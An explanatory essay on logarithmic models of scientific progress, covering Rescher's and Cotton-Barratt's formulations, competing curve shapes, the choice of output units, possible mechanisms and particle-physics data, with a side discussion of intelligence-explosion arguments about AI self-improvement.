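# Logarithmic models of scientific progress, with particle physics as a test case

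## The claim and where it came from

A logarithmic model of scientific progress is the claim that a field's output (such as its discoveries or the precision of its measurements) rises by a fixed amount each time the total effort put into the field multiplies by a given factor. With a logarithm to base ten, 10 units of effort give 1 unit of output, 100 give 2 and 1,000 give 3. The second unit of output therefore takes 90 more units of effort, and the third takes another 900. Output can grow without limit, but each additional unit of effort adds less. After 1,000 units of effort, one more adds about a hundredth of what it would have added after 10.

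A field with logarithmic returns can look healthy from the inside. If cumulative effort grows by 7 percent a year, it multiplies by ten every 34 years, and output rises at a constant rate for as long as that growth lasts. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on how to set research priorities, proposed a general "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many disparate problems. He meant "law" in the loose sense of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how fast computer chips improve, and expected it to hold only over a reasonable range of effort. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already argued for such a law in 1978. Particle physics became an example of it in 2013, more or less in passing, during an argument about artificial intelligence.

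### A line in a list of review notes

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a cleverer successor. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI system would improve if it used its abilities to improve itself, and whether that would be enough to keep the process going.

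Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an illustration. Enrico Fermi's team started it up in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. When k is below one, a chain reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, noting that uranium atoms are not intelligent, but he sorted views on self-improving AI into three groups by the k that each implied.

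The logarithmic model describes the "intelligence fizzle", in which k is below one. On this view, most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, because the space of possible solutions is exponentially large and the easy solutions soon run out. An AI system that puts work w into improving itself therefore gains only log(w). Yudkowsky illustrated this with a world in which engineers can build a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of such machines get only logarithmically more done than one. Nobody in that world has much reason to pay for them, and life carries on mostly as before.

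In the "intelligence combustion" view, k is slightly above one. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting the gains from discovery in further discovery, and supporters of this view see no reason why a change from brains to silicon would alter that. They expect growth to speed up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper, with no single system mattering much compared with the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

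The "intelligence explosion" proper requires a k well above one. Its supporters point to human evolution, where the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. They add that people have never been able to use science to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI system could rewrite its own software or buy more hardware. Yudkowsky defended this position in his longest chapter, so the logarithm entered the debate as the premise of a view he opposed.

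He did not dismiss it, though. His second chapter is largely a list of facts that might bear on the question, some of which support the fizzle and some of which don't. A chess program of fixed design needs exponentially more computing power to look ahead by each further move, which fits the fizzle. But Intel spent exponentially more on research and got exponentially better chips in return. Yudkowsky remarked that a "true cynic" might see exponentially growing investment in science yielding a roughly constant amount of progress per year, and admitted in a footnote that he was that cynic. He suspected that the trouble was partly social, with each new researcher lowering the average contribution. (He called these returns "sublogarithmic", presumably because he was comparing each year's spending with the same year's progress. If both are added up over the decades, the relation is logarithmic.)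 He concluded from the list that nobody should expect one law to cover all the cases.

Readers of the discussion forum LessWrong went through a draft of this that spring. One of them, shminux, posted review notes on 29 April 2013, which shminux described as being at the level of a bright dilettante. Commenting on the second chapter, shminux wrote that "log(n) + log(log(n)) + ..." seemed a good description of the current rate of scientific progress, "at least in high-energy physics", another name for particle physics.

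The claim was one line in a list, with no data. The commenter did not define n, which might be researchers, money or years, or say how to count progress.

Taken literally, the formula breaks down. If n is a million, the terms in base ten are 6, 0.78 and −0.11, and the next would be the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value. Yudkowsky's draft contained the same kind of nested expression, and he changed it after other readers objected. In the September 2013 version, an AI system feeds its gains back into its stock of work, so the returns are log(w), then log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000, the return is 3 at first and 3.001 after reinvestment, so the process fizzles out. The sensible way to read the remark about physics is to keep only the first term, by far the largest, which leaves the plain logarithmic claim.

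### What a collider does

Particle physicists study the smallest constituents of matter, mainly with colliders. A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions to nearly the speed of light and crosses them inside large detectors. Some of the energy of a collision can turn into the mass of particles that neither beam contained. Heavy ones fall apart almost at once. Science News' *A primer on the long-sought Higgs boson* explains that physicists recognise them by the lighter particles left behind. The largest collider is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

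In *Particle Colliders and Concept of Luminosity*, a lecture for accelerator physicists, Herr (2012) gives two figures of merit for a collider: its energy and the number of collisions it produces. Collision energy limits how heavy a new particle can be, because creating a particle takes at least the energy equivalent of its mass. The usual unit is the teraelectronvolt (TeV), a trillion electronvolts. The LHC's two beams have recently run at 6.8 TeV each, giving 13.6 TeV per collision. The Tevatron, the American collider that held the record before the LHC, reached just under 2 TeV.

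The number of collisions matters because the interesting ones are rare. Physicists express how likely a process is by its cross section, which has units of area, as though each process were a target of a certain size. The basic unit is the barn, and most processes that physicists still search for have cross sections of picobarns (trillionths of a barn) or femtobarns (a thousand times smaller). *Luminosity?* (Gillies, 2011) defines luminosity as a measure of how many particles the machine squeezes through a given space in a given time. Adding it up over months or years gives the integrated luminosity, which represents the amount of data delivered and is measured in inverse femtobarns. As CERN's *Why precision luminosity measurements matter* shows, when a cross section in femtobarns is multiplied by an integrated luminosity in inverse femtobarns, the units cancel and the result is the expected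 number of events.

A teaching page by Fermilab LPC, a centre for LHC research at Fermilab in the United States, gives a worked example. On 1 November 2022, CMS, one of the LHC's detectors, recorded about 1 inverse femtobarn of data. The cross section for making a Higgs boson at 13.6 TeV is about 60 picobarns, or 60,000 femtobarns, so that day's collisions produced roughly 60,000 Higgs bosons. At the same pace, a process a million times rarer would happen about once in 17 days, and physicists would still have to distinguish it from everything else in the detector.

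A laboratory can put effort into raising the collision energy, which usually means building a new machine, or into collecting more data by running the existing one for longer and with denser beams. By the end of its third run in the summer of 2026, the LHC had delivered nearly 550 inverse femtobarns, 50 times the combined total of all earlier hadron colliders, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026). (Hadrons are the family of particles that includes protons.) The imaginary one-in-a-million process would have occurred about 33 times in that data. Engineers are now upgrading the machine, aiming to raise the total to more than 3,000 inverse femtobarns.

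### The Standard Model and its last particle

These machines have been testing the Standard Model for half a century. It is the accepted theory of the elementary particles and of every force except gravity, and theorists gave it its present form in the early 1970s. CERN's *The Standard Model* describes matter as consisting of six kinds of quark, two of which make up protons and neutrons, and six leptons, including the electron. The photon carries electromagnetism, the gluon carries the strong force that binds quarks together, and the W and Z bosons carry the weak force that governs some kinds of radioactive decay. The Higgs boson is the detectable sign of a field that gives other elementary particles their mass, and it brings the usual count of particles to seventeen.

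Physicists looked for the Higgs boson for decades without knowing its mass. *Status of Higgs Boson Physics* (Cepeda, Reina and Savard, 2026) recounts how they narrowed the range. Experiments at LEP, the electron–positron collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000, ruled out any mass below 0.1144 TeV, and the Tevatron's experiments excluded masses between 0.156 and 0.177 TeV. In July 2012 the two big LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle at about 0.125 TeV, and later measurements of its properties have agreed with the theory. The Higgs searches at LEP and the Tevatron added no particle to the list of discoveries, but they showed physicists where to look. A curve of scientific progress can change shape depending on whether such results count as output.

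In a personal history of the Standard Model, the theorist Kibble (2014) called the Higgs boson its "final capstone" but said the model is very far from the last word. It leaves out gravity, and it does not explain dark matter or why the early universe ended up with so little antimatter. The LessWrong comment came less than ten months after the Higgs discovery was announced. Physicists had just found the last particle on a forty-year-old list and had no equally definite list of what to look for next.

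### Why particle physics is a tempting test

Particle physics is a better test of a formula for progress than most sciences, where people can't agree on what went in or what came out, because its inputs and outputs are unusually well recorded. The Particle Data Group's *High-Energy Collider Parameters* (2026) lists colliders from several decades with their start and end dates, beam energies and the amount of data they delivered. The Tevatron, for instance, delivered 12 inverse femtobarns per experiment over 24 years. Because the machines are few and large, their costs are comparatively easy to trace. The output is a short list of elementary particles, nearly all with a discovery date.

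It is less clear that the short list is the right measure. Between 2012 and 2026 the LHC multiplied its data many times, but the number of elementary particles on the list did not change. By that count returns have been zero for fourteen years, which is worse than logarithmic. Yet the same group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) reports 3,200 new measurements from 903 new papers. LHC experiments have also discovered many new hadrons, which are composites of known quarks, so by these counts the field is still active. A logarithmic curve would lie somewhere between these two results, and people could probably get the answer they prefer by choosing what to count.

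The first question is whether the logarithmic curve fits once effort and output each have a stated unit. The second is why it would fit. Without a mechanism to explain it, a fit is weak evidence about what the next tenfold increase in effort will produce, and even weaker evidence about other fields. If particle physics slows down because rare events take ever more collisions to see, research that consists of writing and testing software need not slow down in the same way. But if the cause is that people solve the easy problems first, the same could happen in almost any field.

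The remaining question, and the one Yudkowsky and his readers cared about, is what logarithmic returns would mean for AI systems that do AI research. Researchers have since tried to answer it with numerical estimates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the feedback from increasingly capable AI systems doing research against the diminishing returns from making the easiest improvements first. It compares the pace of progress in AI software with the growth in the number of human researchers working on it, and concludes that the software is probably improving faster than the research effort is growing.

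## The formula, its rivals and the choice of units

The logarithmic law fits on one line:

K = a ln(E) + b

In the formula K = a ln E + b, K is a field's output to date, E is the cumulative effort behind it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant a sets how much K increases when effort is multiplied by a given factor. Doubling E adds 0.69a to K and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3a, whether the field starts from a hundred researcher-years or a million. The constant b matters much less because it depends on the unit of effort. Counting in researcher-months instead of researcher-years changes b but not a. The formula can't describe the very start of a field, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

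The slope of the curve is a/E, so the return on one more unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total effort so far. The next unit of output therefore takes about E/a more units of effort. If a is 10, a field that has used 1,000 researcher-years needs roughly 100 more for its next discovery, and by the time the total reaches 10,000, it needs roughly 1,000 more.

The formula also explains how a field can progress steadily while its effort keeps growing. If effort grows exponentially at a rate g, so that E = E₀e^(gt) after t years, the logarithm cancels the exponential and K = agt plus a constant. K therefore rises by ag every year, while output per researcher falls at the same rate as the number of researchers grows. If that number grows by 5 percent a year, output per researcher halves every 14 years.

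### Effort per year and effort to date

"Effort" can mean this year's budget or everything spent so far, and the two are easy to confuse. During steady exponential growth the confusion does no harm, because the logarithms of the two quantities differ only by a constant. If spending has grown by 5 percent a year for a long time, for example, the total to date is always about 20 times the current year's spending. Most of the cumulative effort is then recent. Rescher often repeated that well over 80 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now.

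The two meanings give different predictions when yearly effort stops growing. In Rescher's law, which is the cumulative version, constant yearly effort makes cumulative effort proportional to time, so K = a ln(t) plus a constant and yearly output falls as a/t. A field in its hundredth year then produces a tenth of what it produced in its tenth year. If each year's output is instead the logarithm of that year's effort, a flat budget buys the same output every year.

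Even on the cumulative version, output declines gradually when a field stops growing. After long growth at 5 percent a year, the field has accumulated about 20 years' worth of effort at its current level. At a flat budget, that total takes another 20 years to double, by which point yearly output has halved. Output drops to a quarter of its old rate after about 60 years and to a tenth after about 180.

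### How Rescher got there

As Cotton-Barratt summarises it, Rescher's *Scientific Progress* (1978) starts from the observations that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace and that the resources going into science grow exponentially. If output grows linearly over time while effort grows exponentially, output must be a logarithmic function of effort. This argument reverses the corollary above.

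Rescher's formula expresses an older worry as a definite curve. The philosopher Charles Peirce wrote about the economy of research in 1879, and the physicist Max Planck remarked that every advance in science makes the next task harder.

Rescher's evidence on effort is good. In *Epistemology* (2003), where he restated the law, he reports that the number of American scientists grew by 6 percent a year for most of the twentieth century. The scientific literature grew by about 5 percent a year for two centuries, or roughly tenfold every half century. The British Isles had eleven physics laboratories in the early 1870s and more than three hundred by the mid-1930s.

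The evidence that first-rate discoveries kept a constant pace is much thinner. Rescher points to the size of encyclopedias and survey textbooks, to the number of Nobel Prizes, academy memberships and honorary degrees, and to the growing list of recognised branches of science. Several of these would stay steady whatever scientists discovered. The Nobel committees award one physics prize a year in good years and bad, and an encyclopedia has to fit on a shelf. The list of branches actually counts against him. By his own figures, an American government register divided physics into 90 specialties in 1954 and 210 in 1970. That is growth of 5.4 percent a year, slightly faster than the literature. (The register's broad areas went only from 12 to 16, or 1.8 percent a year, so a defender of the law could pick those instead.)

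Rescher also had a direct argument, which starts by distinguishing information, meaning everything in the literature, from knowledge, the part that matters. He writes the volume of information as I and measures the significance of a new finding by the ratio of what it adds to what was already there, ΔI/I. Adding up those ratios gives the logarithm of I. He found the same idea in the memoirs of the historian Edward Gibbon, who observed that a year is perhaps a tenth of the life one can remember at twenty, and no more than a fortieth at fifty.

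This makes the law true almost by definition, because anyone who values an advance by the percentage it adds to the existing stock has chosen a logarithmic scale before looking at any history. The measure is also strange, since it gives almost no value to Einstein's first paper on relativity, whose roughly thirty pages barely increased the volume of physics literature in 1905.

Rescher was not always careful with the mathematics. He writes that doubling knowledge takes four times the information, which would be true if knowledge grew as the square root of information. In a logarithmic formula, doubling K means squaring the quantity inside the logarithm. In his own table, knowledge rises from 2 to 4 while information rises from 1,000 to 100,000, a factor of a hundred.

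The theory forecasts that scientific progress will slow. Rescher thought spending on science could not keep growing exponentially and would have to level off. *Scientific Progress* calls the result "logarithmic retardation", a phrase quoted in *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981), a critical notice of another of his books. On a constant budget, information accumulates in proportion to time, knowledge grows as the logarithm of time, and the yearly gain shrinks as 1/t. If one step forward takes the field from its twentieth year to its fortieth, the next equal step takes 40 years and the one after that takes 80.

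Rescher points out, though, that the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no finite sum, so a science on a fixed budget would keep making major discoveries forever, at lengthening intervals. He expected later generations to see the five centuries from about 1650 as a one-off episode, as people now see the Bronze Age. Unlike the definition of knowledge, the forecast for a fixed budget could turn out to be wrong, so a field with a flat budget is a particularly informative test of the law.

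### A price for medical research

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, started instead with a theoretical model and predicted logarithmic returns from it. He found Rescher only afterwards, because the prediction had given him better search terms. He uses the same formula in different notation, with benefits B proportional to log(R) plus a constant, where R is the resources invested.

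He wanted it for funding decisions. A funder of medical research needs to know how much further ahead the field will be at each future date because of the extra money. The average value per doll​ar of past research doesn't show this, because most research that nobody does this year will get done later anyway.

Cotton-Barratt shows how to get a figure. Suppose investment in medical research rises by 3 percent a year, and the research adds about six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, or 0.6 months a year. Then each 3 percent increase in the field's total resources adds 0.6 months. This makes the constant a about 20 months, so doubling all the medical research ever done would add about 14 months of healthy life, and multiplying it by ten would add a little under four years.

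The formula also implies that the benefit of an extra grant fades. A donation worth 3 percent of all past spending immediately puts the field 0.6 months ahead. If everyone else's spending continues as before, the total doubles in about 23 years. The donation is then 1.5 percent of what the field would have had without it, and the lead shrinks to 0.3 months. Extra money in a logarithmic field mostly brings forward progress that would have happened anyway. That can still be worth a lot, since people live longer in the meantime.

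The example is only an illustration. It attributes the whole gain in healthy life to research, though some of the gain presumably came from higher incomes, cleaner air and less smoking. It also assumes that total resources rise by 3 percent when yearly investment does, which is a safe assumption only if the growth has been steady for a long time.

Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic law to underestimate returns at the start of a field's life and overestimate them near the end. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, found a pattern like the first in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, where a square root fitted the early phases better than a logarithm.

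### Three curves that look alike

A square root is one case of a power law, K = cE^p, where the exponent p is between zero and one if returns are diminishing. Doubling the effort multiplies output by a fixed factor under a power law, whereas it adds a fixed amount under the logarithmic law. The other main rival is saturation, in which output approaches a ceiling because little is left to find. A simple version is K = ME/(E + s), where M is the ceiling and s is the effort needed to reach half of it.

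All of these curves rise and flatten, and over a short range they are hard to tell apart. The table compares one of each, with constants chosen so that all three give an output of 10 at an effort of 100 and 12 at an effort of 200. The power law has an exponent of 0.26, and the saturating curve has a ceiling of 15.

| Cumulative effort | Logarithmic | Power law | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
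| 150 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| 200 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 400 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| 800 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| 10,000 | 23.3 | 33.6 | 14.9 |

At an effort of 150 the curves differ by about 1 percent, which is too little to detect in measurements of scientific output. At 400 the highest is still only 8 percent above the lowest. If effort grows by 5 percent a year, it takes 28 years to get from 100 to 400, which is most of a scientific career. It takes 94 years to get from 100 to 10,000, where the power law gives more than twice as much output as the saturating curve. A good logarithmic fit to two or three decades of data is therefore weak evidence that the underlying relationship is logarithmic.

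The three curves differ in how much they gain from each doubling of cumulative effort. The logarithmic curve always gains 2. Over two successive doublings starting from 200, the power law gains 2.4 and then 2.9, while the saturating curve gains 1.3 and then 0.8. If effort grows exponentially, yearly output therefore stays constant under the logarithmic curve, rises under the power law and falls towards zero under the saturating curve.

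The models are easier to tell apart under a flat budget. Between the tenth year and the hundredth, yearly output falls to a tenth of its earlier level under the logarithmic law and to about 18 percent under this power law. Under the saturating curve, it falls to about a hundredth for a field already close to its ceiling. Yearly output falls in every case, so evidence for the logarithmic law in particular has to come from how fast it falls.

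Even good data can't fully distinguish a logarithm from a power law. With suitable constants, a power law approaches a logarithmic curve as its exponent p shrinks towards zero, so some small exponent always fits about as well. A historian of science can show at most that p is below some value.

Part of a field can also saturate while the field as a whole does not. Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, argues that each level of research technology reaches "discovery saturation", after which further major findings need the next level of equipment. A plot of discoveries might therefore level off for a single collider but look logarithmic over a century of colliders.

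### The unit of output

So far K has been "output", with no unit, and this hides a serious difficulty. Take the exponential of both sides of the law:

exp(K) = e^b × E^a

If K follows a logarithmic law, exp(K) follows a power law with exponent a. Conversely, the logarithm of any power law is a logarithmic law. The two laws describe the same field measured on different scales.

Computer chips show how much the choice of units can matter. A Slate Star Codex blog post on scientific progress describes Moore's law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Suppose for simplicity that the cumulative effort of chip researchers doubles every ten years. Each doubling of effort then brings five doublings of the transistor count, multiplying it by 32. This can correctly be described as a logarithmic law with steeply diminishing returns if progress is measured in doublings,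 or as a power law with an exponent of 5 and increasing returns if it is measured in transistors.

Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) takes the first view. It treats a discovery in chip-making as a percentage change in transistor size, so the natural comparison is between that percentage and the absolute number of researchers. This is reasonable if each good idea shrinks transistors by some percentage, whatever their size at the time. But that is an assumption about how ideas work, and choosing to measure progress in percentages amounts to choosing the logarithm.

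Cotton-Barratt makes the assumption explicit when he discusses experience curves, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. He supposes that the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. If the number of breakthroughs follows a logarithmic law, the cost follows a power law, which is the experience curve. On this reading, the same process could produce both Moore's law and the roughly constant number of new drugs approved each year in the United States. Progress in drugs looks disappointing next to progress in chips partly because people measure drug progress by counting approvals and chip progress by counting transistors.

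The choice of unit matters less when output hasn't changed much. Slate Star Codex also reports that soybean yields grew by a steady 1 percent a year while crop research grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure. Forty years of 1 percent growth raises yields by about half, so the yearly gain has stayed within a factor of 1.5 whether it is measured in percent or in bushels per acre. Research has grown by far more than that. The choice of unit matters more for quantities that range over many powers of ten, such as transistor counts.

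Rescher faced the same problem because his unit is the discovery, and discoveries differ in importance. He gives three rates of growth for the same science over the same period. The literature as a whole doubles about every 15 years, results of real importance double perhaps every 30 years, and crucial insights arrive at a constant rate. The number of important results therefore grows as the square root of the size of the literature, which is a power law, and only the number of crucial insights grows as its logarithm. Rescher's later *Quality Retardation* (2006) states the general rule that the higher the standard of quality, the slower the growth.

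He also tried to bring the middle standard under his law, arguing that the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the original number. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument replaces the count of important results with the logarithm of that count. Wagner-Döbler notes that a root of total output and a logarithm of total output are not mathematically equivalent.

The same problem arises in particle physics. When physicists average a measurement over many collisions, the random error usually shrinks as the square root of the amount of data. A measurement ten times as precise therefore requires a hundred times the data, and precision follows a power law with an exponent of one half. But physicists could equally count correct decimal places. Each extra place requires a hundred times as much data as the last, so the law becomes logarithmic.

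Some conclusions do not depend on the unit used to measure output. If getting from one named result to the next took ten times the effort of everything before it, rescaling output does not change that. A ceiling also remains, at least when the change is between K and exp(K), because if one stops rising, so does the other. However, whether the curve is a logarithm or a power law does depend on the unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, the extent of progress can be studied only relative to a definition of progress and a choice of indicators, and here the definition determines the shape of the curve.

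The right unit sometimes depends on how the output is used. A physicist who wants to know how many particles are left to find should count particles. In an argument about reinvestment, the right unit is whatever goes back into the research. Yudkowsky's "fizzle" adds the gain, log(w), directly to the work w, which assumes both are in the same unit. Suppose every tenfold increase in cumulative effort doubles the speed at which the system does research. The number of doublings is then a logarithm of effort, but the system reinvests its speed, which is a power of effort with an exponent of about 0.3. After a million units of effort, the system would have gained six doublings and would be working 64 times as fast.

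## Why returns might be logarithmic

A logarithm, a power law with a small exponent and a curve that levels off look so alike over a few decades that the case for the logarithmic law depends heavily on whether some mechanism would produce it. There are at least five candidates. In four of them, a field's subject matter becomes less rewarding as researchers work through it. The fifth is that there may be too many researchers for each to add much.

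### Easy problems first

Cotton-Barratt pictures a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a benefit and a difficulty (the work needed to solve it). His main assumption is that the difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single problem is far more valuable than the rest.

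Suppose that researchers solve the easiest problems first, and that there are m problems for every increase in difficulty by a factor of e (about 2.72). When they reach problems of difficulty D, they have solved K = m ln(D) problems. Their total effort E is about mD, most of it spent on the hardest problems. Combining these gives K = m ln(E) plus a constant, which is the logarithmic law with a equal to m. In this model, the fitted constant a is therefore the density of problems on a logarithmic scale of difficulty.

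Cotton-Barratt's worked example has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes one unit of work, and each later problem takes 5 percent more than the one before. Researchers who take them in order solve 49 with 200 units, 62 with 400, 76 with 800 and 90 with 1,600. Each doubling of work adds 13 or 14 solved problems. The next doubling adds only ten, because all 100 problems take about 2,600 units.

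Researchers seldom know which problems are easy. At the extreme, they know nothing and divide their time equally among all the open problems. Cotton-Barratt modelled this case in a spreadsheet, where researchers solved 16 problems after 200 units, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Returns then shrink more slowly than a logarithmic law requires. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, because the researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer open problems. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9, which is close to logarithmic. He doubts that the distortion matters much, since most fields acquire new questions as they grow. If researchers instead know every problem's benefit and difficulty and start with the problems that have the best ratio of the two, the original argument applies to the ratios, so returns can be roughly logarithmic whether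 researchers know a lot or very little about the problems.

The logarithmic result depends on problems being spread evenly across tenfold ranges of difficulty. If each range contains twice as many problems as the one before, clearing it takes 20 times the work and yields twice the output, which gives a power law with an exponent of 0.23. If each contains half as many, output approaches a ceiling. The same model can therefore produce a logarithm, a power law or a ceiling, depending on a distribution that is very hard to measure, since people mostly learn how hard a problem is by solving it. Cotton-Barratt considers the even spread reasonable for many real fields, but he bases this on plausibility rather than a survey of problems. His model also keeps difficulties fixed, although the solution to one problem often makes the next one easy.

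### The best of many tries

A different mechanism applies where research consists of trying many things and keeping the best. Evenson and Kislev (1976) modeled this in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, with sugarcane breeding as their example. Breeders cross plants, test the seedlings and keep the one with the highest yield. Suppose yields above some minimum follow an exponential distribution, so that seedlings become rarer by the same factor with each additional ton per acre. If the average seedling exceeds the minimum by 1, the best of N seedlings exceeds it on average by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, which is close to ln(N) + 0.58. This average is 2.9 for ten seedlings, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand.

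The best result after N tries is roughly the level that a single try has a 1 in N chance of beating, which lets us estimate it for other distributions. With an exponential tail, the chance of beating a level z is e^(−z), so the best result is about ln(N). With a fat tail, where extreme results are much more common, the chance might fall only as z^(−β), as in the Pareto distribution. The best result is then about N^(1/β), a power law. If β is 3, going from a thousand tries to a million raises the best result from 10 to 100, whereas with the exponential tail it rises from 6.9 to 13.8.

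*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a precise version of the shortcut and applies it to several distributions. The bell curve gives the square root of ln(N), which grows more slowly than a logarithm. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, gives ln(ln(N)), a possible source of the odd second term in the 2013 LessWrong comment. A plain logarithm requires a nearly exponential tail, and there is no obvious reason why scientific ideas should have one.

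If progress is measured by counting record-breaking discoveries, however, its expected growth is logarithmic whatever the shape of the distribution. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, counts the tries that beat all earlier ones. The first try is a record by default, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being one, and the Nth has a 1 in N chance. The expected number of records is therefore the same sum as before, about 7.5 in a thousand tries and 14.4 in a million. The tries must be independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change.

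The tail of the distribution determines how much each new record improves on the last. With an exponential tail, a new record beats the old one by the same absolute amount on average, and with a Pareto tail by the same percentage. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) used the Pareto case to explain why American patenting had stayed roughly flat for forty years while research employment rose sharply and productivity kept growing. If patents are records, their total grows with the logarithm of past research. Each patent raises productivity by the same percentage on average, so productivity grows as a power of past research. Kortum's earlier paper cites estimates of that power generally below 0.1, so doubling all past research would raise productivity by at most about 7 percent.

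Search of this kind slows down only while researchers keep searching the same population. Evenson and Kislev report that a breeding station in Barbados released ten important sugarcane varieties from random crosses between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 its breeders also began crossing plants for chosen traits, and within ten years the new programme had produced 14 commercial varieties. It tested 1,800 seedlings per successful variety for the first five and 2,700 for the next nine, while the old programme, which was still running, tested 13,000 per success. In the full model, basic science keeps raising the average of the population that breeders search. If effort on both basic science and breeding stays constant, yields eventually improve at exactly the rate at which basic science raises that average.

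(The breeding figures show diminishing returns but don't establish a logarithm. Between the fifth new variety and the fourteenth, the total number of seedlings rose 3.7-fold, and a power law with an exponent of 0.79 passes through those two points as well as a logarithm does.)

### Combining ideas

Jones uses the same mathematics to show how the slowdown could disappear. New ideas are often combinations of old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n possible recipes, or about a thousand with 10 ingredients, a million with 20 and a billion with 30. The natural logarithm of 2^n is about 0.69n, so with an exponential tail, each new ingredient improves the best recipe by the same amount, however many ingredients there already are. If a researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, output is proportional to cumulative effort, with no diminishing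 returns.

This requires someone to evaluate all those recipes. Going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds another million, and if each takes a fixed amount of work to test, the number of tries is again proportional to effort and returns are again logarithmic. Jones replies that researchers can quickly discard most combinations, much as chess grandmasters ignore nearly all possible lines of play. The economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. Quick rejection is plausible for food, but less so for drug molecules or particle collisions, where researchers can't identify the bad options without running the experiment. The model also treats every recipe as an independent draw, although two recipes that share 19 of their 20 ingredients probably perform alike. Jones leaves this for later work and expects his result to hold if the similarity falls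 quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients.

The two models differ in how many records they predict. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, Kortum's model predicts a constant number of new records per year, while the simplest version of Jones's predicts a yearly number that grows at the same rate as the number of researchers. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Jones also cites a text-based count of "breakthrough" patents that rose more than 20-fold over the century. But patent law changed during this time, and the breakthrough count was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, so the evidence for Jones's combinatorial model is suggestive at best.

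### Finding the same things again

Some researchers look for the members of a fixed set, such as the chemical elements or the species of mammal. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2017) compares this to collecting cards from packets that each contain one random card. If there are M equally common cards, the probability that a given card is still missing after T packets is (1 − 1/M)^T, so the expected number found is M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^T). With 100 cards to find, a collector will have, on average, about 63 different ones after 100 packets, 87 after 200 and 98 after 400. When only one card is missing, finding it takes another 100 packets on average.

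This is saturation, since successive doublings of effort bring 23 new cards and then 12. But real sets contain both common and rare items. Suppose that each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up each of ten items, a 1 in 1,000 chance for each of another ten, a 1 in 10,000 chance for each of ten more, and so on. The expected number found is 17 after 1,000 draws, 27 after 10,000 and 37 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in draws adds ten items, so the logarithmic law appears again, for the reason Cotton-Barratt gives, but with rarity in place of difficulty. It holds until the rarest group runs out.

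Vempaty and his co-authors wanted to explain the S-shaped curves that Samuel Arbesman and others had fitted to discoveries of mammals, elements and minor planets. When all items are equally common, their model reproduces only the upper half of the S. If the number of draws per year is constant, discoveries come fastest at the start, so the early acceleration must have another cause, perhaps a growing number of searchers.

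The model also assumes that people search at random, which good researchers avoid. Someone who never looks in the same place twice finds things at a steady rate until none are left. Collisions in a collider, however, are random draws, and nearly all of them repeat something already known.

### Costlier instruments

Rescher explains his law by the cost of equipment. He describes science as exploring ranges of temperature, pressure, energy and other physical quantities, starting from the conditions that human senses evolved to handle. Beyond those conditions, scientists need instruments, and each new generation is roughly ten times as capable as the last.

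Rescher's account contains no equation, but a simple example yields one. Suppose each generation of instruments brings three major findings and costs five times as much as the previous one. If the first costs 1 unit, cumulative spending is 1, 6, 31, 156 and 781 units, while the findings add up to 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. After the first couple of generations, every fivefold increase in spending adds three findings. This is a logarithmic law in which the constant a is 3/ln(5), or about 1.9.

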